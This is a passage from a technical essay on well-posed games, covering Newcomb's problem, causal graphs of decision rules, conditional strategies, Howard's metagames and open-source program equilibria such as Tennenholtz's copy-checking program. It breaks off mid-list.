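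The usual story is therefore underspecified, but adding that 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers find the box full can fix it. The agent then has all the numbers that the evidential calculation needs, and none of them is a probability for the agent's own choice. Adding that the predictor is also right 99% of the time in Levi's sense would be a mistake. Rabinowicz shows that conditional probabilities in both directions can determine the probability of the act, and here they would force the agent to think one-boxing exactly 50% likely.

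Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem's legitimacy against critics including Maitzen and Wilson. Burgess compares it to the toxin puzzle, in which a person wins a prize for intending today to drink a mild poison tomorrow, whether or not they then drink it. In both cases, someone can have a reason to intend an action without having a reason to do it.

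Richard Jeffrey, the founder of evidential decision theory, came to think that Newcomb problems are not decisions at all. He argued that an agent who knows so much about the correlation between acts and predictions can't regard their choice as a cause of what happens, and so can't see it as free. Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that an agent's beliefs about an immediately available act are closely tied to its causes. By deciding, the agent creates new evidence that outweighs the old correlation. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and counterexamples to Jeffrey's theory.

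Spohn, who introduced the ban on probabilities for acts, has argued both for and against leaving the source of an act out of the model. If a model treats acts as uncaused, then whatever an act doesn't influence is also statistically independent of it. The choice then can't be correlated with the prediction, so the agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Spohn defended this view for more than 20 years but gave it up in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003). The new model includes the agent's state of mind before acting, which may cause both the act and the prediction. Taking one box can then be rational, and so can cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

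By the checklist for well-posed games, the repaired problem passes. The agent's strategy and a random draw for the predictor's errors determine one result. (Letting the agent see the prediction before choosing creates a circularity, which the next section takes up.)

### Drawing the boundary

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs, which can make the metaphors "outside the game" and "observed only indirectly" exact. In a causal graph, each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. A *mechanised* causal graph adds a second node for each variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule.

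Take the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, and call the players' actions D₁ and D₂ and their decision rules R₁ and R₂. If observation is indirect, there is an arrow from each rule to the same player's action and an arrow from player 1's action to player 2's action:

R₁ → D₁ → D₂ ← R₂

Without inspection, the only path from player 1's rule (R₁) to player 2's action (D₂) goes through player 1's action (D₁). Inspection adds an arrow directly from R₁ to D₂. In the simultaneous game, player 2 doesn't see D₁, so that arrow is the only connection between R₁ and D₂.

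One can test for the extra arrow by forcing player 1's action from outside, for example by making player 1 cooperate whatever R₁ prescribes. If observation is indirect, R₁ then has no effect on player 2's action, so P(D₂ | do(D₁ = d), R₁ = r) is the same for every rule r, where "do" marks an imposed action. If player 2 can inspect the rule, this probability may vary with r.

Newcomb's problem is a case of inspection. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph of the problem, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, but none runs from the choice to the prediction. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice as if something outside had set it, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the choice. The choice then carries no information about the prediction, so taking both boxes looks better. Evidential decision theory keeps that arrow, so the choice is evidence about the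 rule and hence about the prediction. Functional decision theory evaluates the rule as if the rule itself had been set, which affects both the choice and the prediction. These last two theories recommend taking one box.

MacDermott and colleagues also make a remark close to the commenter's requirement. One could measure the causal effect of an act with a randomised trial, by finding similar agents who face the same problem, assigning each an act at random, and recording what they get. But the experimenters must make the assignments from outside the system, so that a predictor could not have foreseen them. Suppose they toss a coin for each agent. If the predictor can't foresee the toss, the box is equally likely to be full in both groups, and the two-boxers average $1,000 more. If the predictor foresees the tosses with 99% accuracy, the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000,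 and the trial no longer isolates the effect of the act.

So something must come from outside the game, but it need not be the decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues note that experimenters could assign rules at random instead of acts. The predictor could then read each agent's rule, and the trial would measure the effect of having that rule. The choice made outside the game would be the choice of a rule instead of an act. The commenter's own proposal makes the same change when it replaces the game between programs with a game between programmers, who must not be able to read each other's minds.

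*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) reviews the causal games that Lewis Hammond and colleagues introduced in 2023. In these games, an arrow from one player's rule to another's means that the first rule matters for choosing the second, not necessarily that the second player can inspect the first rule. In one example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm sees only the worker's education. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. If only hard workers go to university, the firm should hire every graduate. If everybody goes, it should hire graduates only if more than a third of workers are hard-working. The firm's best rule therefore depends on the worker's rule, even though the firm never sees that rule.

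Suppose the worker secretly switches to another rule after the firm has settled on its own rule. A firm that sees only education will treat each graduate as before, but one that reads the worker's rule can react to the switch.

A graph with only these nodes can't represent the opponent that scans for the word "if", because that opponent responds to wording rather than the rule. The graph needs another node for the source code, with one arrow to the player's rule and another to the opponent's action. MacDermott and colleagues use a similar node as the common cause of two players' rules when both run the same code.

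### What players can still learn indirectly

Without the extra arrow, players can still find out a good deal about each other:

- **Past moves.** A player can respond to anything that an opponent has already done in the game. In a repeated game, a long record of moves may reveal most of the opponent's decision rule, though only for situations that have come up.
- **Reputation.** A player can learn how an opponent treated other people. The opponent may then behave well partly to influence those who will hear of it later.
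- **Assumed rationality.** A player who knows an opponent's payoffs can work out what a rational opponent would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a whole field that studies how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality bear on their choices. Rabinowicz points out that for most purposes it's enough if each player believes that the *others* are rational, believes that everyone believes this about the others, and so on. No player has to predict their own choice. In the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who believes that the other player is rational and wants only money can expect defection without having seen a line of code.

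## What goes wrong when each player's choice depends on the other's?

In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, only player 2 can respond to the other player's action. Suppose instead that both players can. Each then has the four rules player 2 had: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player's action, or do the opposite. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, calls people who follow these rules the Naive, the Cautious, the Reliable and the Inconsistent.

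A pair of actions fits a pair of rules if each player's action is the one their rule prescribes in reply to the other player's action. The table lists every fitting pair, with player 1's action first.

| Player 1's rule | Player 2 always cooperates | Player 2 always defects | Player 2 matches | Player 2 does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | CC | CD | CC | CD |
| Always defect | DC | DD | DD | DC |
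| Match | CC | DD | CC or DD | none |
| Do the opposite | DC | CD | none | CD or DC |

Twelve of the 16 pairs of rules produce exactly one result. If both players match the other's choice, they can both cooperate ($10 each) or both defect ($1 each), and their rules don't determine which. If both players do the opposite of the other's choice, one has to cooperate and the other has to defect, but the rules don't determine who defects and gets the $11. These two pairs fail the uniqueness condition (A3).

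If one player copies the other's move and the other does the opposite of the copier's, no pair of moves is consistent with both rules. If the copier cooperates, the other player defects, so the copier must defect; if the copier defects, the other player cooperates, so the copier must cooperate. The existence condition (A2) therefore fails whichever of them is player 1.

Continuous-time games have the same two faults, but they also have infinitely many moves. This game has only two players with two actions each. No tree can represent it, because each move would have to come after the other.

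The two faults occur together. Each of the four pairs of actions fits exactly four pairs of rules, because two of player 1's rules prescribe player 1's action in that pair and two of player 2's rules prescribe player 2's. That makes 16 fits for 16 pairs of rules, an average of one each, so if some pair of rules has two results, another must have none. The same argument works for any finite number of players and actions, as long as players may choose any rule.

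Commercial promises can fail in this way too. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. The shops can't both keep their promises, because each shop's price would have to be $50 lower than the other's.

### Filling the gaps

One response is to let players randomise. Each player's rule then sets their probability of cooperating based on the other's. If player 1 matches and player 2 does the opposite, both cooperate half of the time, because no other pair of probabilities fits both rules. The forum post *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* appeals to a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some pair fits whenever both rules are continuous. But randomising makes the uniqueness problem worse, since two matchers can now cooperate with any probability,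 provided it's the same for both. Discontinuous rules can also still fail. For example, no pair fits when a matcher meets a player who cooperates for certain if the matcher's probability is below one half and defects for certain otherwise.

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, fill the gaps by stipulating a rule. If one of the results that fit is at least as good for every player as all the others, the players get that result. Otherwise they all get zero. Two matchers therefore get $10 each, and the other three troublesome pairs get nothing. The completed table has two equilibria in pure strategies, one where both players always defect and one where both match.

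The zero payoffs can strongly affect how people play. According to Bastianello and Ismail, any combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome when there are four or more players. The players can choose their rules so that anyone who deviates alone leaves no result that fits all the rules, and gets zero. Nothing in the base game would carry out this punishment. Bastianello and Ismail also consider a milder convention, which pays the average over a set of candidate results. A matcher who meets a player doing the opposite then gets $5.50 instead of nothing. The two conventions produce different well-posed games, and the players' rules don't determine which one they are playing.

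### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier ran into a similar problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive moral constraints from self-interest. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people who have the same disposition and defects against everybody else. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises Gauthier's argument that it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealings with others who have it, and that it is rational to act on the disposition once one has it. The argument requires people to see each other's intentions at least fairly well, which Gauthier called transparency.

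Holly Smith objected in 1991 that Gauthier's disposition of constrained maximisation is circular. Suppose Alice and Bob are both constrained maximisers. Alice will cooperate only if Bob will, and Bob will cooperate only if Alice will, so each needs to know the other's choice before making their own. They could consistently both cooperate or both defect, as could two players who each match the other's choice. Gauthier assumes that they cooperate when he argues for acquiring the disposition, but its definition doesn't establish that they do.

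The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more careful version of the rule, which is to cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did, and otherwise to defect. Against someone who matches your choice, this clearly means cooperating. But if Alice and Bob both follow the rule, how Bob would respond to her cooperation depends on how she would respond to his. It isn't clear how a program with this rule would move against a copy of itself, or whether it would move at all.

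Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality*, turned dispositions like Gauthier's into programs and entered them in a tournament where they could read and run each other's code. If two programs are each written to determine the other's move and do the opposite, they will probably loop forever without moving. Danielson's constrained maximiser only approximates Gauthier's, but it cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and it defects against unconditional defectors. It still can't produce a move against some opponents.

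Danielson preferred a "reciprocal cooperator", which does as well as the conditional cooperator against all of these opponents except the unconditional cooperator, from whom it takes $11 instead of $10. In Philipps's example, a conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price, while a reciprocally cooperative one does so only if the customer bargains. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster. Danielson defended it by arguing that supporting unconditional cooperators indirectly supports the defectors who prey on them.

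Danielson's contest is hard to score because his programs have no result against some opponents. Doing well can therefore only mean doing well against a chosen set of opponents. Against the four simple rules, by contrast, one could in principle compare a rule with every alternative.

### A prediction that the agent can falsify

Transparent Newcomb is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Suppose the predictor is perfect and acts as a matcher, filling the million-dollar box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box and leaving it empty if it predicts that the agent will take both. The agent has four possible rules, and two of them cause trouble. The right-hand column shows how a different kind of prediction changes the results.

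| The agent's rule | Payoff if the predictor forecasts the act | Payoff if the predictor forecasts the response to a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one box only if it's full | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take one box only if it's empty | no consistent result | $0 |

An agent who follows the last rule makes any prediction of its choice wrong. If the predictor expects one-boxing, it fills the box, and the agent takes both boxes. If the predictor expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only that box.

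MacDermott and colleagues discuss two repairs. One, from Christopher Meacham, is to ban policies that falsify the prediction. This removes the last row of the table but leaves the row above it, where a full box and an empty box are both consistent with the agent's rule. The ban also lets the agent take both boxes on seeing a full one, and take one box on seeing an empty one, but forbids a policy that combines these two choices. Rapsch found the same drawback in restrictions on continuous-time strategies.

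The other repair, which Gary Drescher proposed and MacDermott and colleagues adopt, is to have the predictor forecast what the agent would do *on seeing a full box*. Every rule then has exactly one result. In the last row, the predictor foresees that the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one, so it leaves the box empty. The agent takes the empty box and gets nothing. This doesn't falsify the forecast, which was about a full box the agent never saw.

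To see why this works, consider what depends on what. If the predictor forecasts the act, the dependencies form a cycle:

act → prediction → act

The second arrow is there because the agent sees the box. A decision rule, by contrast, is complete before the agent sees anything. This agent's rule is a list with two entries, one for a full box and one for an empty box. The predictor looks up the entry for a full box and fills the box or leaves it empty. Then the agent looks at the box and follows the entry that applies. Each step uses only what is already settled:

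rule → prediction → act ← rule

Making the predictor less reliable wouldn't remove the conflict. Suppose the story says only that the box is full in 99% of the cases in which an agent takes one box. If the agent takes one box only when that box is empty, the true figure is 0%. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the problem isn't fundamentally about causation, since such an agent's behavior makes even a purely statistical claim false. There is no such conflict if the prediction depends on the agent's rule, because any probabilities for the prediction given the rule are consistent with any probabilities for the act given the prediction.

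### Why no game can include every strategy

In the repaired problem, only the predictor reads a rule, while the agent just sees a box. Now suppose that both players can read each other's strategies before acting and can respond to them in any way.

Let S₁ and S₂ be the players' sets of strategies. A strategy for player 1 specifies an action, C or D, against each of player 2's strategies, so it is a function from S₂ to {C, D}. With no restrictions, S₁ contains all such functions, and S₂ likewise contains all functions from S₁ to {C, D}.

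Suppose S₂ has n members. Player 1 can reply to each of them in two ways, so S₁ has 2ⁿ members. Since 2ⁿ is always greater than n, S₁ is larger than S₂. By the same reasoning, S₂ is larger than S₁, which is a contradiction. Completing the sets one at a time doesn't help, because the process never ends. If player 2 starts with 2 strategies, player 1 needs 4, then player 2 needs 16, then player 1 needs 65,536.

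Infinite sets have the same problem, by an argument of Georg Cantor's. Suppose someone claims to have paired each strategy y in S₂ with a function f_y from S₂ to C and D, so that every such function appears in some pair. Define a new function g by

g(y) = the opposite of f_y(y).

For every y, the functions g and f_y give different replies to y, so g is missing from the pairing. The functions therefore outnumber the strategies in S₂ even if S₂ is infinite, and the contradiction remains. Adding more actions doesn't remove it. The contradiction disappears only if the players have a single action and therefore no choice to make.

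The problem remains even when players choose programs rather than functions, so that many programs can respond in the same way. Suppose both players choose from one collection of programs, and every pair of programs produces definite actions. Then the collection can't include a program for every way of responding to an opponent. One way of responding is to do the opposite of what the opponent does against a copy of itself. If a program P in the collection responded this way, it would cooperate against a copy of itself if and only if it defected, which is impossible.

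The strategy sets of an unrestricted inspection game are therefore undefined, so the game fails the first question on the checklist. Any version that can be defined must exclude some responses, as versions restricted to computer programs do.

Kalai and colleagues use a limited list of "commitment devices", each of which responds to the opponent's device and not to the opponent's resulting action. In one example, a divorcing couple plays a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough lawyer, who never cooperates. Each can also cooperate or defect without a lawyer. A four-by-four table gives the outcome for each pair of choices, so there is no circularity. But the table includes only three of the 16 possible ways to respond to four devices. For instance, it doesn't include a lawyer who cooperates only with tough lawyers.

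The undercutting shops have a similar way out. If each undercuts the price that the other *posts*, both post $500 and sell at $450.

A more ambitious idea is to keep every response that is continuous, meaning that similar opponents get similar treatment. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) asked whether a space X of agents, each of which cooperates with some probability between 0 and 1, could be rich enough for every continuous way of responding to the agents in X to belong to one of them. The program P is no longer an obstacle, because an agent that reverses its own probability of cooperating can cooperate with probability one half. Garrabrant (2017) named this the converse Lawvere problem and posed a stronger version. The answer to the original question is no, at least if the set of continuous responses has an exponential topology.

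### Nigel Howard's metagames

Nigel Howard found a different restriction in 1971. His metagames stack strategies in levels, and a strategy can respond only to strategies below it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first steps are:

1. Both players choose C or D. There are 2 × 2 = 4 profiles.
2. Player 2 chooses one of the four rules for responding to player 1's action, while player 1 still chooses C or D. This is the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, with 8 profiles.
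3. Player 1 chooses how to respond to each of player 2's four rules, which can be done in 16 ways. There are now 16 × 4 = 64 profiles.

At step 3, every profile has exactly one result, because player 1's strategy takes player 2's rule and gives player 1's action, and player 2's rule takes that action and gives player 2's. The number of strategies grows just as it does in the counting argument, but Howard stops at a chosen level instead of requiring a complete set.

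Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome at step 3. Suppose that player 2 matches, and that player 1 cooperates with a matcher and defects against anybody else. Player 1 gets $10, and would get $1 by defecting against the matcher. Player 2 can't gain by switching either:

| Player 2's rule | Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | C | C | $10 |
| Always cooperate | D | C | $0 |
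| Always defect | D | D | $1 |
| Do the opposite | D | C | $0 |

Nigel Howard found that the same is true if the players swap roles, and at every higher level. In *Prisoner's dilemma* (1976), he presents this solution as descriptive, not normative. He shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium but does not say that anyone should cooperate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what this implies for rational players, since it is unclear how they would decide which level to play at and who gets to be the matcher. Choosing a strategy in a metagame also seems to mean forming an intention that the other player can see. Once player 1 has cooperated, the matcher could gain $1 by defecting, so player 1 needs a reason to expect the matcher to follow through. Player 1 would have one if the matcher were a program that can't depart from its strategy. Conditional strategies are therefore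 more convincing as designs for agents than as moves by people.

J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) describes a similar ladder based on computing time. Two programs that start by simulating each other fall into an infinite regress, so the tournament needs a time limit. A program on a fast computer may still have time to work out what a program on a slow computer will do. If the fast program always copies the move it forecasts, the slow program gets $10 for cooperating and $1 for defecting, so it does best to cooperate. But an even faster program could forecast the fast one's move. If the only rule is that programs must stop eventually, the ladder has no top, and no program can forecast all the others.

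### Players on the same level

In Nigel Howard's scheme, one player is always a level above the other. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* considers what happens when neither is. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Suppose each driver's reaction is to swerve if the other goes straight and to go straight if the other swerves. Each also plans, one level up, to read the other's reaction and go straight if that will make the other swerve.

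If one driver carries out their plan and the other reacts to it, the one who reacts swerves and the other goes straight. If both carry out their plans, they crash. The strategies are complete, but they don't determine whether the drivers crash or, if they don't, which driver swerves. A driver might try to work out the other's level and go one higher, but if both do this, they will loop. Having more players causes a further problem, because even if one of three players is a level above the other two, those two are still on the same level as each other.

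The post also describes a "metathreat hierarchy", which is meant for equals. Both players' strategies are partly random, and the two keep responding to each other. Each combination of responses has a definite long-run frequency, and the result is drawn at random according to these frequencies. Suppose, for example, that two players repeatedly update their actions at the same time, and that each makes a random mistake in one update out of a hundred. If one matches and the other does the opposite, all four pairs of actions come up equally often, and each player gets $5.50 on average. But two matchers also average $5.50, because a single mistake leaves their actions mismatched until another mistake happens. Under Bastianello and Ismail's convention, the same two matchers get $10 each.

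*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes stable loops, such as two players who each match the other's choice, from unstable ones, such as a player who matches and a player who does the opposite. It relates these loops to compositional game theory, which builds complicated games out of simple ones and uses arrows to show how information flows between them. The arrows can't form a loop in which each decision responds to the other. To model such a loop, a modeller has to add a "crystal ball", a component that predicts the other player's choice, and let the player respond to the prediction instead.

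If a player responds to a prediction of the other's action instead of the action itself, the game has no loop, but the prediction may be wrong. In an unstable loop, any prediction of a definite action would be wrong. If both players try to match each other, a prediction of either action could come true, so the predictor needs a rule for choosing between them. Programs that simulate each other, or search for proofs about each other, are attempts to build such a predictor.

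## Does a game become well posed when players submit programs?

A rule that responds to the other player's action may need an action that doesn't exist yet. Responding to the text of the other player's program avoids this problem, because the text is complete before either program runs. Several economists and computer scientists have used this to build games in which each player's behaviour depends on the other's and every combination of programs still has a definite result.

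### Tennenholtz's program game

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. Suppose two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Each benefits if the other opens theirs but would rather keep their own closed, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Instead of choosing directly, each submits a program to a computer. The computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other's text.

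Players have to write their programs in a small language. A program can store an action in a variable, test whether two items are the same, and branch on the result. The command DO selects an action and ends the run. DO(1,0) means cooperate, DO(0,1) means defect, and DO(½,½) means cooperate with probability one half. P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two programs, and MY INDEX identifies the player a program is acting for. The language has no loops, so every program stops.

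With these comparisons, a program in a two-player game can find out only whether its text is identical to its opponent's. It can't search the other program for the word "if" or run it to see what happens.

In Tennenholtz's setup, a program is valid if it always reaches exactly one DO with a definite action, whatever the other players submit. If anyone submits an invalid program, they get a payoff worse than any in the base game, and everyone who submitted a valid one gets a payoff better than any in it. Bastianello and Ismail also fill gaps with a stipulated payoff, but their players can threaten each other with it because it depends on how the rules combine. Tennenholtz's penalty depends only on a player's own program, so a player can always avoid it.

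The program game passes all four questions on the checklist:

1. **Are the strategy sets defined?** Yes. The grammar determines which texts are valid, and one can check a text without knowing what the opponent has written.
2. **Does every profile have an outcome?** Yes. Each program makes a finite number of comparisons between finished texts and then reaches a DO. Neither waits for the other's output.
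3. **Does every profile have only one outcome?** Yes. Two given texts are either identical or not, so each program follows one branch to one DO. If the DO includes probabilities, the profile leads to one probability distribution, and to one outcome once the computer has made its random draw.
4. **Does anything other than the profile and chance affect the outcome?** No. Programs A and B, which share a decision rule, are two different strategies here, so the wording is part of the profile.

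The game also meets Rapsch's condition on the tree. Each player has a huge number of program texts to choose from, but the game has only a few stages, because the players submit their programs and the computer makes its draws.

Some of this is easy only because the language is so weak. For richer languages, Tennenholtz would require every program to reach a DO regardless of what the others submit. That requirement is clear, but because of the halting problem, nobody can write a checker that always tells whether a program meets it. It also excludes some sensible programs, such as one that runs its opponent and copies the result. That program works against an unconditional cooperator but would run forever against a copy of itself.

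The organisers could instead set a time limit and a default action for programs that exceed it. Every pair of programs then produces a result, and nobody has to predict which programs will halt. But the limit and the default become part of the rules, and changing either can change who wins.

### The copy-checking program

In the standing example, consider the program

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0)
ELSE DO(0,1)
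```

which cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets $10. Now suppose player 1 submits any other valid program. The texts no longer match, so player 2's program defects. Player 1 gets $1 by defecting, nothing by cooperating, and something in between by randomising. (An invalid program does worse still.) Player 1 therefore can't gain by switching, and neither can player 2. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, which is just a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

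Here is the table for four of the available programs. The last is the copy-checker with a redundant STOP command at the end, which changes only the program's text.

| Player 1's program | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy-checker | Copy-checker with STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $10, $10 | $0, $11 | $0, $11 | $0, $11 |
| Always defect | $11, $0 | $1, $1 | $1, $1 | $1, $1 |
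| Copy-checker | $11, $0 | $1, $1 | $10, $10 | $1, $1 |
| Copy-checker with STOP | $11, $0 | $1, $1 | $1, $1 | $10, $10 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but the program that always defects no longer has an advantage. The copy-checker does at least as well as that program against every opponent in the table, and does better against another copy-checker. In Tennenholtz's programming language this holds against every possible opponent, because no program can single out the copy-checker for punishment.

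The table also shows a weakness of the copy-checker. Its two versions would behave identically if each met its own twin, but they defect against each other. Suppose there are 100 equally natural ways to write the program and each player picks one at random. They match one time in 100, so each player expects 0.01 × $10 + 0.99 × $1 = $1.09. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call the program CliqueBot and complain that a population of such programs would split into cliques that defect against each other. A list of acceptable partners would help a little, but the programmers would have to anticipate one another. The copy-checker is therefore a poor design for meeting strangers, but the game is still well posed because every cell of the table has exactly one entry.

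J. V. Howard published this program before Tennenholtz, in 1988, under the name MIRROR. He noted that R. P. McAfee had independently established the result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard wrote the program in BASIC, while McAfee expressed it as a formula in the theory of computable functions. Howard credits the economist Ken Binmore with the underlying idea of studying players who have their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads. Later authors also count Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) among the precursors.

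Tennenholtz's language lets a program refer to its own text by name. Howard had to do without this, so a program needed another way to recognise itself. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. Howard instead writes the instructions once and then repeats them in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches its quotation, and that the rest is the same quotation in quotation marks. The program stays finite because one quotation serves for both checks.

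Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors, in which everyone plays everyone else once. With the payoffs used here, a defector gets $1 against each of its nine opponents, for a total of $9. A copy of MIRROR gets $10 against each of the four other copies and $1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of $45.

One objection is that two identical programs are really one player, so there is no Prisoner's Dilemma between them. Howard replied that programs could compare only the code that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else. One could even write two programs that recognise each other but not themselves. The players' payoffs also remain separate. Each player still prefers $11 for themselves to $10 each, but doesn't go after the extra dollar because that would require a different program text.

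### Which payoffs can programs support?

Tennenholtz's second theorem covers any finite game with any number of players. It depends on each player's *threat point*, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player if the player responds as well as possible. For player i it is

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff),

where the strategies are those of the base game and may be mixed. In the standing example, if player 2 defects, the best player 1 can do is to defect as well and get $1. Player 2 can't push player 1 any lower, so v₁ = $1, and by symmetry v₂ = $1.

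A combination of payoffs is *feasible* here if the players can produce it in the base game using mixed strategies, each randomising independently. It is *individually rational* if nobody gets less than their threat point. Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones.

For example, suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half of the time. Player 1 gets $10 half of the time and never gets the $1 bonus for defecting, which makes $5 on average. Player 2 always gets $10 and gets the bonus half of the time, which makes $10.50. Both can submit this program:

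```
IF P1 = P2 THEN
    IF MY INDEX = 1 THEN DO(1,0)
    ELSE DO(½,½)
ELSE DO(0,1)
```

Both players submit the same text, but it behaves differently for each because it checks which player it is acting for. If player 1 submits a different program, player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most $1 instead of $5. If player 2 switches instead, player 2 gets at most $1 instead of $10.50. So this is an equilibrium, even though one player gets more than twice as much as the other.

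The split can be even more unequal. If player 2 cooperates only one time in ten, player 1 gets $1 and player 2 gets $10.90. This is still an equilibrium because player 1 can't get more than $1 by switching programs. No equilibrium gives a player less than $1, since a program that always defects guarantees that much. The theorem shows which agreements programs can enforce but doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

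With more players, the common program includes a list of punishments. If player 3 submits a different text, the other players' programs jointly hold player 3 to v₃. If two players deviate, the remaining programs check the players in order and punish the first deviator, so a program designed for single deviations still has a definite response to several.

Players can get lower payoffs if they can only randomise separately. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. A fair coin that decides who fights would give each player 5 on average. If each instead fights independently with probability x, each gets 2x² + 10x(1 − x) on average, which is at most 3⅛. In the standing example, separate draws can reach every average payoff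 that a shared coin could, because a player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the other's action and one that depends on their own.

### Commitments and contracts that refer to one another

Kalai and colleagues get a larger set of payoffs from a more abstract model. Each player i has a set Dᵢ of commitment devices, such as lawyers or newspaper advertisements. A response function R assigns a pair of base-game actions to every pair of devices:

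R(d₁, d₂) = (player 1's action, player 2's action).

Any function R will do. As with the divorce lawyers, R takes the devices themselves as its inputs, so no circularity can arise.

Kalai and colleagues make commitment voluntary by also giving each player a neutral device for every action in the base game. Each neutral device plays its action whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's device can't distinguish one neutral device from another, so a player can choose not to be read. Even with this option, hiring the flexible lawyer in the Prisoner's Dilemma version with lawyers is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the other spouse does.

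Kalai and colleagues prove that for any finite two-player game, a single set of voluntary devices supports every individually rational combination of payoffs, including those that need a shared coin. The players can make the coin themselves by including a number between 0 and 1 in each device and using the fractional part of the two numbers' sum as the random draw. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, the fractional part is uniform whatever the other picks, so neither player can rig it. Kalai and colleagues have the players randomise when they choose their devices, whereas Tennenholtz's programs randomise when they run.

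But someone has to supply the list of devices and the function R. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a newspaper or a legal body could check that advertisements lead to definite prices. They leave open whether players could develop such devices by themselves.

Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, object to choosing the list of contracts by hand. Pennsylvania exempts residents of another state from its income tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. A modeller who added a contract called "reciprocal" to the list, and declared that two states which both sign it exempt each other, would be assuming the cooperative result instead of deriving it. The contracts also can't simply refer to what the other party does, because they could then conflict like the undercutting shops' promises.

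Peters and Szentes instead let players write any contract they can express in a fixed language of arithmetic. Every text in the language has its own Gödel number. A contract c is a definable function that takes the number of the opponent's contract and returns an action. If [c] is the number of c, player 1's action is c₁([c₂]) and player 2's is c₂([c₁]), so each pair of contracts determines one pair of actions.

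A reciprocal contract has to mention its own number. Writing that number into the text changes the text, and therefore changes the number. The solution is to start from a template with a blank, x:

cₓ(n) = C if n is the number of *the text you get by filling in the blank of text number x with x itself*, and D otherwise.

Let k be the number of this template, and suppose we fill in its blank with k. The italicized phrase then describes the template with its blank filled in by k, which is the contract itself. So the contract cₖ cooperates if the opponent's contract has the number [cₖ], and otherwise it defects. This copy-checker uses the same trick as Howard's quotation. The language could already express it without a special word for reciprocity.

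This language has far more contracts than Tennenholtz's has programs, but by the counting argument it still can't express every response. Some of the functions it can express aren't computable, so a pair of contracts may have a definite result that no computer could be relied on to find. A definite result is enough for a well-posed game by the definition used here, but not for players who need to know what they are signing. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) raises a similar problem for programs. If designers can't foresee the outcome of even a single match between their programs, it makes little sense to model the designers as being in equilibrium.

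Peters and Szentes get a result like Tennenholtz's when everyone knows everyone's payoffs. When players have private information, contracts support fewer outcomes than a central authority could achieve by designing the whole arrangement.

### Is this still the Prisoner's Dilemma?

The commenter on the 2012 tournament said that two programs that can read each other only seem to be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore has long held a harsher view of attempts to justify cooperation in that game. Binmore (1994), in *Game Theory and the Social Contract, Volume 1*, argues that much of the literature on social cooperation analyses an irrelevant game and does it badly. Applied to programs, the charge of irrelevance would be:

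1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2's action stays the same whichever action player 1 takes.
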